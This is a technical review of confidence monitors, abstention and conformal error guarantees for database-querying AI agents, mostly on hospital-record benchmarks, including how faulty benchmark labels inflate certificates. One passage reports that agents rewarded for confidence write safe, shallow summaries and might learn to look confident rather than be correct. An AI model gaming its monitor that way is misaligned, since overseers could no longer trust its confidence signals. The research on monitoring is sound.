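1. Before the agent takes a step, the answerability classifier reads the question. If the estimated probability that it is answerable is below a threshold, Sentinel declines and the agent never starts. The threshold is the strictest one that wrongly stops at most 0.5% of answerable questions in a set of past cases.
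2. After each step, both classifiers read the question and everything the agent has done so far, and update their estimates.
3. If the estimated chance of a correct answer falls below a second threshold, Sentinel ends the run. RS(c) gives no credit for saved steps, so no formula yields this threshold. The team tried different values on past cases and kept the one with the best score, choosing the one that saved more steps if there was a tie.
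4. If the agent reaches an answer, Sentinel uses Chow's rule to decide whether to deliver it or withhold it.

To make estimates partway through a run, the classifiers must train on unfinished trajectories. A run with three steps produces four training examples: the question alone, then the question with one, two and three steps. All four are labeled with the run's outcome. If the potassium run ends with the wrong count of 5, even the example with only the question is labeled a failure. The final answer appears only in the last example, so the classifier cannot use information that would not yet exist during a real run.

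The raw estimates were overconfident. In the calibration set for GPT-4o mini, 44% of delivered answers had a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were right. Isotonic regression corrected this by fitting a non-decreasing step function to past cases and replacing each raw score with the success rate for its step. Unlike Platt scaling, it does not assume a particular curve. On new questions, answers with a corrected estimate between 0.7 and 0.8 were right 77.7% of the time. Across the five agents, the final estimates had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.07, compared with about 0.25 for the raw scores.

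To decide whether to deliver an answer, Sentinel also computes ten features of the run, such as the share of queries that failed or returned nothing and the number of joins that the schema does not declare. The join count could flag the query from BIRD that matched client numbers against account numbers. In practice, errors, empty results and the number of steps helped most, and the schema checks added little.

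### Five agents on hospital questions

The test used EHRSQL, a benchmark of questions about hospital records, with MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. Song and colleagues set aside about 2,100 questions for the final test, with no templates shared with the questions used for training or calibration. The AUROC column is for Sentinel's correctness classifier. A score of 0.24 here corresponds to 24% in the earlier tables.

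| | Unmonitored answers that were right | AUROC | RS(1) alone | RS(1) with Sentinel | RS(9) alone | RS(9) with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.76 | +0.08 | +0.24 | −3.02 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 0.79 | −0.02 | +0.21 | −3.53 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.71 | −0.23 | +0.06 | −3.91 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22% | 0.92 | −0.46 | +0.10 | −5.72 | +0.03 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.7% | 0.92 | −0.46 | +0.04 | −4.64 | +0.03 |
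| Refusing everything | – | – | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

With GPT-4o at c = 1, Sentinel lowered coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of delivered answers from 54% to 69%. Out of 100 questions, the agent gives about 45 right answers and 39 wrong ones without Sentinel, and about 38 right and 17 wrong with it. Sentinel therefore withholds about three wrong answers for every right one, but nearly a third of the delivered answers are still wrong.

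The score rose by 0.16, from 0.08 to 0.24. Song and colleagues also report a gain of 0.21, but that compares Sentinel with refusing every question (0.24 − 0.03), not with the unmonitored agent. The gains also depend on the marking method, which used a language model to check each answer against the reference and allowed differences in form. Under exact matching, only 52% of GPT-4o's delivered answers counted as correct, and the gain over refusing every question fell from 0.21 to 0.03.

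At c = 9, Sentinel withheld almost every answer because GPT-4o's estimated chance of being right exceeded the required 0.9 on only three test questions. Avoiding a score of −3.02 is a large improvement, but a hospital could do equally well by not using the agent. At this penalty, Sentinel shows only that the agent is not good enough, which the hospital could also learn by measuring the agent's accuracy.

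Most of the gain at c = 1 came from the delivery check, since only 3% of the test questions were unanswerable. The answerability check would matter more if users often asked for missing data, but it is easier on EHRSQL than in real use. EHRSQL's unanswerable questions come from about 16 short templates, and a program that only counted the words in the question detected them with an AUROC of 0.955. The classifier may therefore have partly learned the benchmark's style.

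All five agents use models from 2024 or early 2025, which limits how far the results apply to current agents. An agent that is right on 95% of the questions it answers would earn 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points per answer at c = 9, even without a monitor. The conclusion that no agent is fit for high stakes therefore applies only to these five. It is still untested whether Sentinel could detect the 5% of answers that such an agent would get wrong.

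Current agents may be harder to monitor. Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-4-mini were the easiest to monitor because their failed runs were full of database errors and hasty guesses. GPT-4o failed less often, and its failed runs looked much like its successful ones. Llama was weaker than GPT-4o but even harder to monitor, so the difficulty doesn't simply increase with model strength. If a current agent's errors are mostly silent, its trajectory will contain fewer warning signs.

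### What early stopping saves

At c = 1, ending runs early removed 13% of GPT-4o's steps without lowering its score. Across the five agents, it removed 13% to 28% of steps and lowered scores by at most 0.01 points. At c = 9, it removed 42% of GPT-4o's steps, but Sentinel would have withheld nearly all of those answers anyway, and refusing every question outright would have removed all of the steps.

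The savings at c = 1 are modest in absolute terms. For GPT-4o they total 29 minutes over the whole test, or less than a second per question. Running GPT-4o cost about $110, roughly a cent per question if that figure covers all 10,440 questions in the study. The savings also do not account for the computation the classifiers need. Early stopping would save more for an agent that runs for dozens of steps, if a monitor can recognise failing runs early enough.

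In some kinds of long run, an agent's confidence partway through probably cannot reliably predict whether its final answer will be correct. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on research questions that took an average of 14 to 32 steps. They recorded the models' stated confidence and token probabilities at every step. Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. At the final step, stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining the signals did not improve early prediction.

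Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained a detectable switch to a new line of search, and the average run had 8.5. Confidence before a switch applies to an approach the agent later drops, so it gives little information about the final answer. Early confidence was more informative on coding tasks. For GLM-4.7, the AUROC before the end of a run was 0.66 to 0.72 on coding tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on research questions. A coding agent changes files as it works, which makes it harder to start over with a different approach.

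A data agent that only reads a database is closer to the research agents, because a failed query leaves the data unchanged. When the hospital agent searched for 'Potassium' and got 0, a monitor might have flagged the run as failing, but the agent found the correct spelling two steps later. Stopping it at the failed search would have been premature, even though it later made a different mistake.

Sentinel did better early on, probably because it had learned which kinds of question each agent gets wrong. For GPT-4o, its AUROC was 0.705 before the first step and 0.762 by the end, so much of the early warning came from the difficulty of the question. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the first step raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.898, because many of the agent's failures showed up in the database's replies. The runs were also short, at about three steps for an ordinary question, which left less room for changes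 of direction.

An alternative is to let the agent finish, then restart the task if its final confidence is low. Li and colleagues compared a method that restarts the task, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong, with one that makes the agent pause and rethink during the run. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks. It still depends on the agent doubting its wrong answers, so an agent that confidently counts tests instead of patients would never trigger a restart. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, but these accounted for only 46% of all failures.

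### Confidence at every step

*Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation* (Song, Jeong and Sung, 2025) presents TrustEHRAgent, a system for hospital records built on GPT-4.1 mini. Each time the model writes code to query the database, it also rates its confidence from 0 to 10, under instructions to be highly critical. The same model then reads the question, the steps with their ratings and the proposed answer, and grades the answer from 0 to 4.

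The system averages the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of using only the most likely grade. If grades 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.1. Dividing by the maximum grade of 4 gives a confidence of 0.78. This allows much finer thresholds than five whole grades would.

In one test, a user asked what "ac embl internl jug vein" stands for. It means acute venous embolism and thrombosis of the internal jugular veins, a type of blood clot. The agent searched a table of medical terms, then the procedure codes, then the individual words, and found no match. Its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.40. The final confidence was 0.499, and the system declined to answer. This case is fairly easy because each failed search was a visible sign of trouble.

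The same team proposed a measure called hallucination-controlled accuracy, or HCAcc@k%. It is the largest share of all questions that the agent can answer correctly while at least k% of the answers it gives are right, which keeps selective risk at or below (100 − k)%.

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. From most to least confident, the results are right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong.

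| Answers shown | Right | Share of shown answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Top 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Top 7 | 5 | 71% |
| All 10 | 6 | 60% |

HCAcc@0% is 60%, which is ordinary accuracy. HCAcc@70% is 50%, because the agent can show its top six or seven answers and get five right. HCAcc@90% is 20%, because the third answer is wrong and including it would lower accuracy among the answers shown to below 90%.

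The measure is somewhat optimistic because it picks the best threshold using the correct answers to the test questions. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand and will usually do a little worse.

Song, Jeong and Sung tested the agent on 580 questions about MIMIC-III and 580 about eICU, another database of intensive-care records.

| | HCAcc@0% | @50% | @70% | @90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
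| MIMIC-III, TrustEHRAgent | 62.1% | 62.1% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| MIMIC-III, SQL agent | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0% | 0% |
| MIMIC-III, Python agent | 48.0% | 44.1% | 0% | 0% |
| eICU, TrustEHRAgent | 59.8% | 59.8% | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| eICU, SQL agent | 40.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| eICU, Python agent | 40.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a user accepts that up to 30% of the answers shown may be wrong, TrustEHRAgent correctly answers 44% of the 580 MIMIC-III questions. If the limit is 10%, it correctly answers only about 3% (about 19 questions). Like Sentinel with GPT-4o, it can make an unreliable agent less unreliable, but it finds very few answers that meet a strict standard.

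The two comparison agents used the same confidence method, so the difference in the table must come mainly from how well the agents query the database and how recognisable their mistakes are. The zeros therefore do not show that step-by-step confidence is better than other methods. A separate comparison, in which TrustEHRAgent ran without the step ratings, is better evidence, and there the ratings helped mostly at the stricter limits.

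Data from the whole run can also help estimate confidence without asking the model for ratings. Zhang and colleagues' method calculates 48 features from the token probabilities, such as how much they vary within a step and how they change between steps, and fits a simple logistic formula to past runs. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, it cut ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the improvement there came from correcting the general level of confidence, so the method would still often fail to tell right answers from wrong ones. It also requires token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

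### Uncertainty as a training reward

All the methods so far leave the agent unchanged. In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) also used uncertainty to train the agent. Their agent summarises multi-omics data, which combine several kinds of molecular measurement, such as gene activity and chemical changes to DNA. A typical task is to describe which measurements are associated with survival in one type of cancer. The agent can make up to six database queries or other tool calls before it writes a summary.

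The first kind of uncertainty concerns which tables to use. The software runs the same task five times and records the share of runs that used each table. For each table used in at least one run, it computes the entropy H of the two outcomes, used or not used, and then averages H over those tables. If all five runs use the survival table and three also use a gene-activity table, H is 0 for the first and 0.97 for the second. The average is 0.49, which suggests that the agent is unsure where the relevant data are.

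The second kind concerns the summary. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was about its wording. It is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 2 if every probability was a half. When the agent is in use, the software multiplies perplexity by a measure of how much the summary differs in meaning from the summaries from the other runs. It withholds the summary if the product and the table uncertainty are together too high.

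During training, the agent receives one reward for code that runs, one for the number of relevant facts it finds, and one equal to 1 divided by the summary's perplexity. Uncertainty over tables serves only as a filter and is not part of the reward, because measuring it takes several runs of every task.

Stoisser and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on a public cancer database with 45 tables and a private one with over 2,000. They compared the trained model with the untrained version and with a standard SQL agent based on o4-mini. A language model split each summary into claims and checked them against the data.

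| | Correct claims per summary, cancer data | Share correct | Correct claims per summary, private data | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SQL agent | 3.6 | 67% | 3.0 | 67% |
| Untrained agent | 1.5 | 63% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Trained agent with filter | 9.9 | 94% | 8.4 | 90% |

Training accounts for most of the gain. On the cancer data, the trained agent already produced 8.4 correct claims per summary before filtering, and 82% of its claims were correct. The filter also has a drawback, since at the chosen setting the agent answered only 70% of the tasks on the private data.

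The timing of the confidence reward made a large difference. Without a confidence reward, only 33% of the trained agent's claims about the cancer data were correct, about half the rate of the untrained model. With a constant confidence reward, 65% were correct, but only 25% were useful. The best version gave confidence the most weight once the agent had found a moderate number of facts, and 43% of its claims were useful.

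Among the agents trained with a confidence reward, the one with the constant reward had the lowest summary uncertainty, but far fewer of its claims were correct than in the best version. An agent rewarded for confidence can earn the reward by writing safe, shallow summaries, which makes its confidence a weaker indicator of the quality of its work. Song and colleagues raise a similar concern that an agent trained with Sentinel might learn to look confident instead of being correct.

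The team also asked each agent to predict how long patients would survive, using its own summaries. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs that the agent puts in the right order; random guessing gives 0.5. The untrained agent scored 0.32, the trained agent 0.63, and the standard SQL agent 0.22.

The untrained agent's score of 0.32 is well below chance, and the trained agent's 0.63 is modestly above it. Ignoring ties, reversing the untrained agent's predictions would have given 0.68, slightly better than the trained agent. Stoisser and colleagues attribute the untrained agent's low score to its reliance on features it knew from the literature instead of reading the data correctly. Training fixed this. The comparison does not include an agent trained without the confidence reward, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from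 that reward.

### A filter for function calls

Some agents call prepared functions instead of writing SQL. A hospital might offer a function that counts patients with a given test result, and the model would supply the test name, the limit and the dates. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for such calls. The model answers the same request up to five times. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, uses the differences between the calls to estimate whether they are reliable. If they seem too uncertain, the software replaces them with "I don't know".

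Their score is the number of correct calls minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. On answerable questions this equals RS(1). With Llama 3.2 3B on APIGen, a set of synthetic function-calling tasks, the filter raised the score from 0.34 to 0.54. It reached 0.45 using only the text of the calls and 0.53 with token probabilities added, so the model's internal states added only 0.01.

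APIGen is the fairest of the tests because, in most of the others, the training questions were reworded test questions with the same functions and correct calls.

Sentinel's gain with GPT-4o mini at c = 1 was about the same, from −0.02 to +0.21. The models and tasks differ too much to show which method is better, but the two have different weaknesses. Like self-consistency, the filter runs the model several times per request and misses mistakes that the model repeats. In one case, the model had to average a list of decimal numbers and called a function for whole numbers all five times. The filter can also reject correct calls that differ only in format, such as 3x² written in two ways. Sentinel needs only one run per request and can learn that the agent often fails on a certain kind of question, even if the agent would give the same answer every time. But it needs thousands of past runs with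 known outcomes.

### Moving a monitor to another agent or database

Song and colleagues trained a new pair of Sentinel classifiers for each of the five agents, using that agent's runs. They did not test a pair on an agent it had not seen, so their results don't show whether a hospital could keep its monitor after replacing its model.

Other monitors have transferred fairly well. Broecker and colleagues trained their filter on one of three small models and applied it to the others. The scores for Phi and Qwen fell slightly, and Llama did best with the filter trained on Phi. Zhang and colleagues trained a general version of their method on several kinds of task and tested it on GAIA, which was not part of its training. It had the lowest calibration error there of the methods they compared.

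Averages can hide serious errors on individual agents, though. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, studied a program that predicts whether a coding agent will succeed and stops the run once the predicted probability of success or failure reaches 95%. Cao trained it on some of ten agents and applied it to the rest, using 4,989 runs. Calibration error typically differed by only 2 to 4 percentage points between two new agents evaluated with the same trained program. But the program overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents and the tasks. Cao could not confirm them on a second benchmark, partly because the predicted probability of success never got high enough there to stop a run.

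With an error of 14 percentage points, answers released at an estimated 90% confidence would be right only 76% of the time. At high stakes (c = 9), they would lose an average of 1.4 points each. A new agent therefore needs a fresh set of checked answers, even if the old monitor still ranks its answers well.

Moving to another database is probably harder. Repeated database errors are a bad sign in any hospital, so a monitor that relies on them might still work. Sentinel's answerability classifier uses the question and the agent's steps as input, but never the schema. Before the first step it has only the question, so its prediction depends on what it learned from past cases about the contents of one database. If a second hospital records allergies and the first did not, the classifier may still reject a question about penicillin, because the wording is the same. Song and colleagues suggest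 eICU as the next test, but nobody has yet reported how Sentinel performs on a second database.

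## Guaranteed error limits and the labels behind them

A confidence threshold that kept errors low on past questions may allow more errors on new ones. Conformal methods use a set of checked answers to choose a threshold with a mathematical limit on future errors. The threshold and its limit together are called a certificate. The limit holds only if new questions resemble those in the checked set, and it means little if the answers were checked incorrectly.

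### Choosing the threshold

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a short procedure for this, which works as follows for a data agent that may abstain.

1. Collect n questions that the agent has answered with a confidence score, and label each answer right or wrong. These are the calibration questions.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers with a confidence at or above it. Users would have seen these errors.
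3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the agent declines every question.
4. From then on, show only answers whose confidence reaches the threshold.

Suppose a hospital labels 199 answers and wants a limit of 10%:

| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | (Wrong + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 170 | 34 | 17.5% |
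| 0.6 | 150 | 27 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 128 | 19 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 96 | 11 | 6% |

The procedure picks 0.7. The added 1 counts the next question as an error, because nobody knows yet whether the agent will get it right. It also means a small calibration set cannot support a strict limit. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, a 10% limit requires at least nine labelled questions and a 1% limit at least 99.

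The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. If they are uninformative, the threshold ends up so high that the agent declines most questions.

The limit applies to the error rate averaged over both the choice of calibration questions and the new question, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies. A hospital that happens to label an easy set of 199 questions will get a threshold that is too low, and its error rate will stay above 10% for as long as it uses that threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits were over the limit.

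### Marginal and selective limits

The 10% limit in the example applies to marginal risk, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. At the chosen threshold, 19 of the 128 answers shown are wrong, a selective risk of about 15%. A doctor reading one of those answers would want the limit to apply to selective risk.

The procedure above cannot guarantee that. It relies on the number of wrong answers shown never rising as the threshold rises. Selective risk can rise, because a higher threshold may withhold a right answer and leave the wrong ones as a larger share of the rest. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a weaker guarantee for such cases:

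selective risk ≤ α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one calibration question is removed, and E[K] is its average. With 199 questions, a 10% target and E[K] = 2, the guaranteed error limit is 11.8%. K tends to be small when confidence ranks answers well.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a stricter guarantee, under which selective risk may exceed the limit for at most a chosen share δ of possible calibration sets. The simplest version adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) to the observed error rate among the m answers shown. With δ at 10%, certifying a 10% limit takes 150 shown answers if none are wrong, or about 600 if 5% are wrong. The hospital's 128 answers would be too few even if they were all right. Tighter formulas help somewhat. Across 716 combinations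 of model, task, confidence score and limit, the simplest formula certified 51 and the best one certified 80.

### The least an agent has to abstain

An operator can check whether a limit is realistic before choosing a threshold. Suppose an agent that answers every question is wrong 30% of the time, and the limit is 10%. A perfect selector would withhold only wrong answers.

If the limit is on marginal risk, at most 10 questions in 100 may receive a wrong answer. The selector has to withhold 20 of the 30 wrong answers, so the agent abstains on 20% of questions.

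That leaves 80 answers, of which 10 (12.5%) are wrong, so a limit on selective risk requires more abstention. If the selector withholds a share a of all answers, it needs

(0.3 − a) / (1 − a) ≤ 0.1

which gives a ≥ 0.2 / 0.9, or 22.2%.

For a base error μ and limit α, the minimum abstention rate is μ − α for marginal risk and (μ − α) / (1 − α) for selective risk. Kotte proves that no selection method can have a rate below the second figure, and extends the formula to partly wrong answers. In 159 cases where the base error exceeded the limit, no method abstained less than the minimum, not even one that was given the correct answers.

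Real selectors abstain much more than a perfect selector would. In Richardson's study, GPT-4o mini got 55% of its BIRD questions wrong. With a 30% limit on selective risk, a perfect selector could have answered 64% of the questions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the queries together, allowed answers to 27%, of which 24% were wrong. With a 20% limit, a perfect selector could have answered 56%, while a small classifier trained on the same databases answered 21%, GPT-4o as the only judge 9%, and agreement among samples 1%. None of these thresholds had a formal guarantee, which would have required a further margin.

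The minimum abstention rate is low for an accurate agent. At 97% accuracy and a 1% error limit, the agent only has to abstain on about 2% of questions. But the selector then has to identify two of the three wrong answers in every 100, and any right answers it withholds by mistake add to the abstentions.

### When new questions differ from the old

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, new questions have to come from the same mix as the calibration questions, and the agent and the data have to behave as before.

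A live hospital database can easily break this assumption. A new ward may start using the agent and ask questions that need joins nobody needed before. The laboratory may rename its tests, or the supplier may update the model. Users who get good answers to simple questions may move on to harder ones. The same question can also become riskier. If doctors start repeating potassium tests more often, a query that counts tests instead of patients will go from usually right to usually wrong, with no change in the agent's confidence.

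Kotte tested such shifts with six open models on tasks including extracting names from text and answering factual questions. Kotte set each threshold on one dataset, with an error limit of 10%, and applied it to another. The error exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. It also did so in 14 cases when the threshold was adjusted after each answer according to whether the answer was right. The test was harsh because the base error on the new data was between 40% and 84%. With more gradual changes, the same adjustment cut the share of failures from 60% to 4%.

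A monitor that abstained whenever it could not certify the limit had no failures in the 16 cases. But it needs the right answer to every question, including those the agent declined. A hospital would rarely have that information, because most wrong answers go unnoticed.

Moving to new databases sometimes has little effect on the error rate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* reports that a threshold set for 10% risk on nine databases gave an average risk of 9% to 11% on ten others, judged by the same kind of labels. However, all 19 databases came from the same benchmark, with questions in a similar style. Confidence scores that depend on training may transfer less well. Richardson trained several models to recognise correct queries, and their AUROC fell from 0.77–0.80 on familiar databases to 0.66–0.67 on new ones.

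### RTS: a conformal check on tables and columns

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a conformal method before the model writes a query. Its system, RTS, monitors a model as it lists the tables and columns the query will need.

1. The model, a version of the open Deepseek-7B trained for this task, writes the list one token at a time.
2. Small classifiers read the model's hidden states at five of its layers. Each estimates whether the current token is a branching point, where the list departs from the correct one.
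3. Each classifier returns the verdicts it cannot rule out: "correct", "branching point" or both. A cutoff set on labelled lists ensures that the true verdict is among them at least 90% of the time.
4. RTS combines the five results by majority vote, adding them in random order. The guarantee for the combined result is weaker, at 80%.
5. If "branching point" is still a possible verdict, RTS stops. It can decline the question or ask a person whether a particular table or column is relevant.

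RTS reads hidden states instead of token probabilities because the trained model gave its tokens a probability close to 1 whether they were right or wrong. Asking a person is practical because more than 90% of the wrong lists had only one or two branching points. Once someone corrected those, the model completed the list correctly.

The guarantee averages over all tokens, most of which are correct, so it does not ensure that RTS catches 80% of branching points. On BIRD, however, the share RTS caught stayed above the guaranteed level.

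| BIRD development questions | Tables | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Lists exactly right, without abstention | 79.7% | 75.3% |
| Lists exactly right, among those RTS completed | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| Abstained when the list would have been wrong | 19.1% | 22.0% |
| Abstained when the list would have been right | 12.8% | 13.5% |

RTS caught nearly all of the wrong lists, but about two in five of its abstentions were unnecessary. A perfect selector would have reached 98.9% accuracy on tables by abstaining on 19.4% of questions, while RTS abstained on 31.9%. Chen and colleagues also tried a second model that could override an abstention. It cut unnecessary abstentions on tables from 12.8% to 2.2% of questions, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to 90.8%.

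When RTS could ask a person instead of abstaining, it did so on about a third of the questions, and about 96% of its lists were right. That test relied on accurate answers from the person. In a separate study with 20 students, 95.8% of column lists were right when the students knew SQL and 93.3% when they did not. The beginners had more trouble with hard questions, where their answers about columns were 89% accurate.

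A correct list of tables and columns does not guarantee a correct query. Even with perfect lists, Deepseek-7B answered only 66.2% of BIRD questions correctly. With human help it answered 64.7%, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. On the potassium question, a model could have the right table and columns and still write `COUNT(*)`. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes. BIRD may also have marked some right answers wrong in the third of questions that Deepseek-7B missed with perfect lists.

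### How a label goes wrong

Most text-to-SQL studies label answers by execution accuracy on a single test database. If that database has three patients with high potassium in March and one high result for each, a query that counts patients and a query that counts high results both return 3, so the wrong query is also labeled correct.

The same coincidence can inflate the agent's confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled queries count tests and 20 count patients. On the test database all 50 return 3, so agreement is 100%. On a database with repeated tests, the two groups return different numbers and agreement falls to 60%. Calibration on the test database therefore treats a wrong query as correct with full confidence, and the error never counts towards the limit.

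Such coincidences are rarer with a test suite, which is a set of databases with the same schema but different contents. A query is labelled right only if it returns the same answer as the reference query on all of them. One database in which a patient has two high results would be enough to show that `COUNT(*)` is wrong.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* shows roughly how much this matters on Spider, whose suite has dozens of databases per schema. The team found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results on the single database that comes with the benchmark. Only three of those pairs also returned identical results across the whole suite. The team also made small changes to reference queries, such as removing a condition or a DISTINCT. Of 832 changed queries that gave a different result from the original somewhere in the suite, 7% gave the same result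 as the original on the single database.

A test suite can also be too strict and reject a query that works on any realistic database. Its databases are generated automatically and may contain data that would never occur in practice, such as one country name with several country codes.

### Reference queries with errors

A test suite still treats the reference query as correct, but recent audits have found many incorrect reference queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to flag suspicious questions, and SQL experts decided each case. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. An earlier audit had found an error rate of 32.3%. In the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%) had errors. The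 Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after this audit, so the current rate may be lower.

These figures include ambiguous questions and wrong hints as well as wrong queries. In BIRD Mini-Dev, 185 questions (37%) are unambiguous but have some other error. The age calculation in some medical questions, for example, subtracts the patient's year of birth from the current year, so the result is one year too high until the patient's birthday.

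Other audits found lower but still substantial error rates. *MCI-SQL* corrected 412 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions, or 27%, and most often only the query needed correcting. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 245 errors in Spider's development set of 1,034 questions. The paper's own system had failed on 183 of the affected questions and passed on 62. The spread between audits suggests that error rates depend heavily on how strictly auditors treat ambiguity.

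A faulty reference query can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, or a wrong answer to be marked right if the agent makes the same mistake. Jin and colleagues found both effects with the potassium mistake, leaving DISTINCT out of a count, when they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents. For one agent, CHESS, correcting only the reference query turned 12 answers from wrong to right, five of them because the original reference had left out DISTINCT. Another agent lost credit for two answers because it had left out DISTINCT too.

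The corrections raised CHESS's accuracy from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to joint first. Other agents moved by up to nine places. With only 100 questions, some of that movement could be due to chance, but a buyer who relied on the original ranking could easily have chosen a worse agent.

### Model judges as labels

A language model judge can label answers without a reference query by reading the question, the schema and the agent's query. This avoids faulty references and coincidental matches but adds the judge's errors. In Richardson's study, the best single judge had an AUROC of 0.78, which is useful for ranking answers but too low for its verdicts to replace checked labels.

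The judge may also overlook mistakes that depend on the database. When GPT-4o mini received only the question and the query, its AUROC was 0.692. Adding the schema left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.688, while adding BIRD's hints about the data raised it to 0.724. The model seems to have checked mainly whether the query's logic fitted the wording of the question. That check could catch a query that counts tests instead of patients, but probably not one that uses a column the hospital stopped filling in years ago.

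The choice between a judge and a strict comparison can also determine whether a method appears to work. For example, most of Sentinel's gain over refusing every question disappeared under exact matching.

### One certificate under three sets of labels

*Certified Against Which Oracle?*, published in September 2026 by a team at the Army Medical University in Chongqing, measures how much the choice of labels changes a certificate. The team used 508 reworded questions from Spider, covering 19 databases, and four open SQL-specialised models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. They fixed the main analysis before generating the data.

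A model wrote 50 queries for each question, and self-consistency over their results gave the answer and its confidence. The team then used conformal risk control to set a threshold, with a 10% limit on marginal risk. They calibrated on half of the questions, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

In the standard version, the single database served both to group the queries and to label the answers. The team then measured the risk of the same certificates with the full test suite:

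| Risk of certificates set at 10% | By single-database labels | By test-suite labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| XiYanSQL-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% |

All four certificates were within the limit when judged by their own labels, but three had nearly twice the promised risk or more when judged by the stricter labels. The gap between the two sets of labels remained with all five of the other confidence scores the team tried, including two that used only token probabilities and no database results.

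When the team used the suite for both grouping and labelling, the risk measured by the suite returned to about 10%. The systems gave almost the same answers as before, but XiYanSQL declined about an additional 5% of all questions and the others declined an additional 14% to 17%.

The error rate measured with the suite may not reflect the true risk. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the 521 answers that passed on the single database but failed on the suite, and it classed only 26% of them as real errors. It attributed 37% to ambiguous questions, 21% to suspected faults in the reference query and 16% to unrealistic test data.

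Some of the suspected faults are easy to confirm. One reference query looks up a student as 'timmothy' when the database has 'Timmothy', so it finds nobody, and a model that returned the student's phone number was marked wrong. Another sorts fuel economy figures that are stored as text, so it orders them alphabetically and returns the wrong car.

Two SQL experts then checked 153 reference queries without knowing which ones the AI had flagged. They found faults in 55% of the flagged queries, 20% of those the AI had examined but not flagged, and 7.5% of a sample it had no reason to examine. From these results, the team estimates that about 17.5% of all 508 reference queries are faulty. When both of the AI's passes agreed, the experts confirmed 91% of its flags if neither pass had called the case borderline, but only 28% if at least one had. An AI audit is therefore a good way to choose which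 labels people should check first, but it can't replace human review.

Two other experts judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models. They ran each query but did not see the reference query, confidence score or existing label. They agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong in 97.9% of cases.

| Risk of certificates set at 10%, one run | XiYanSQL-32B | Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
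| By single-database labels | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| By test-suite labels | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| By expert judgement | 20.0% | 17.2% |

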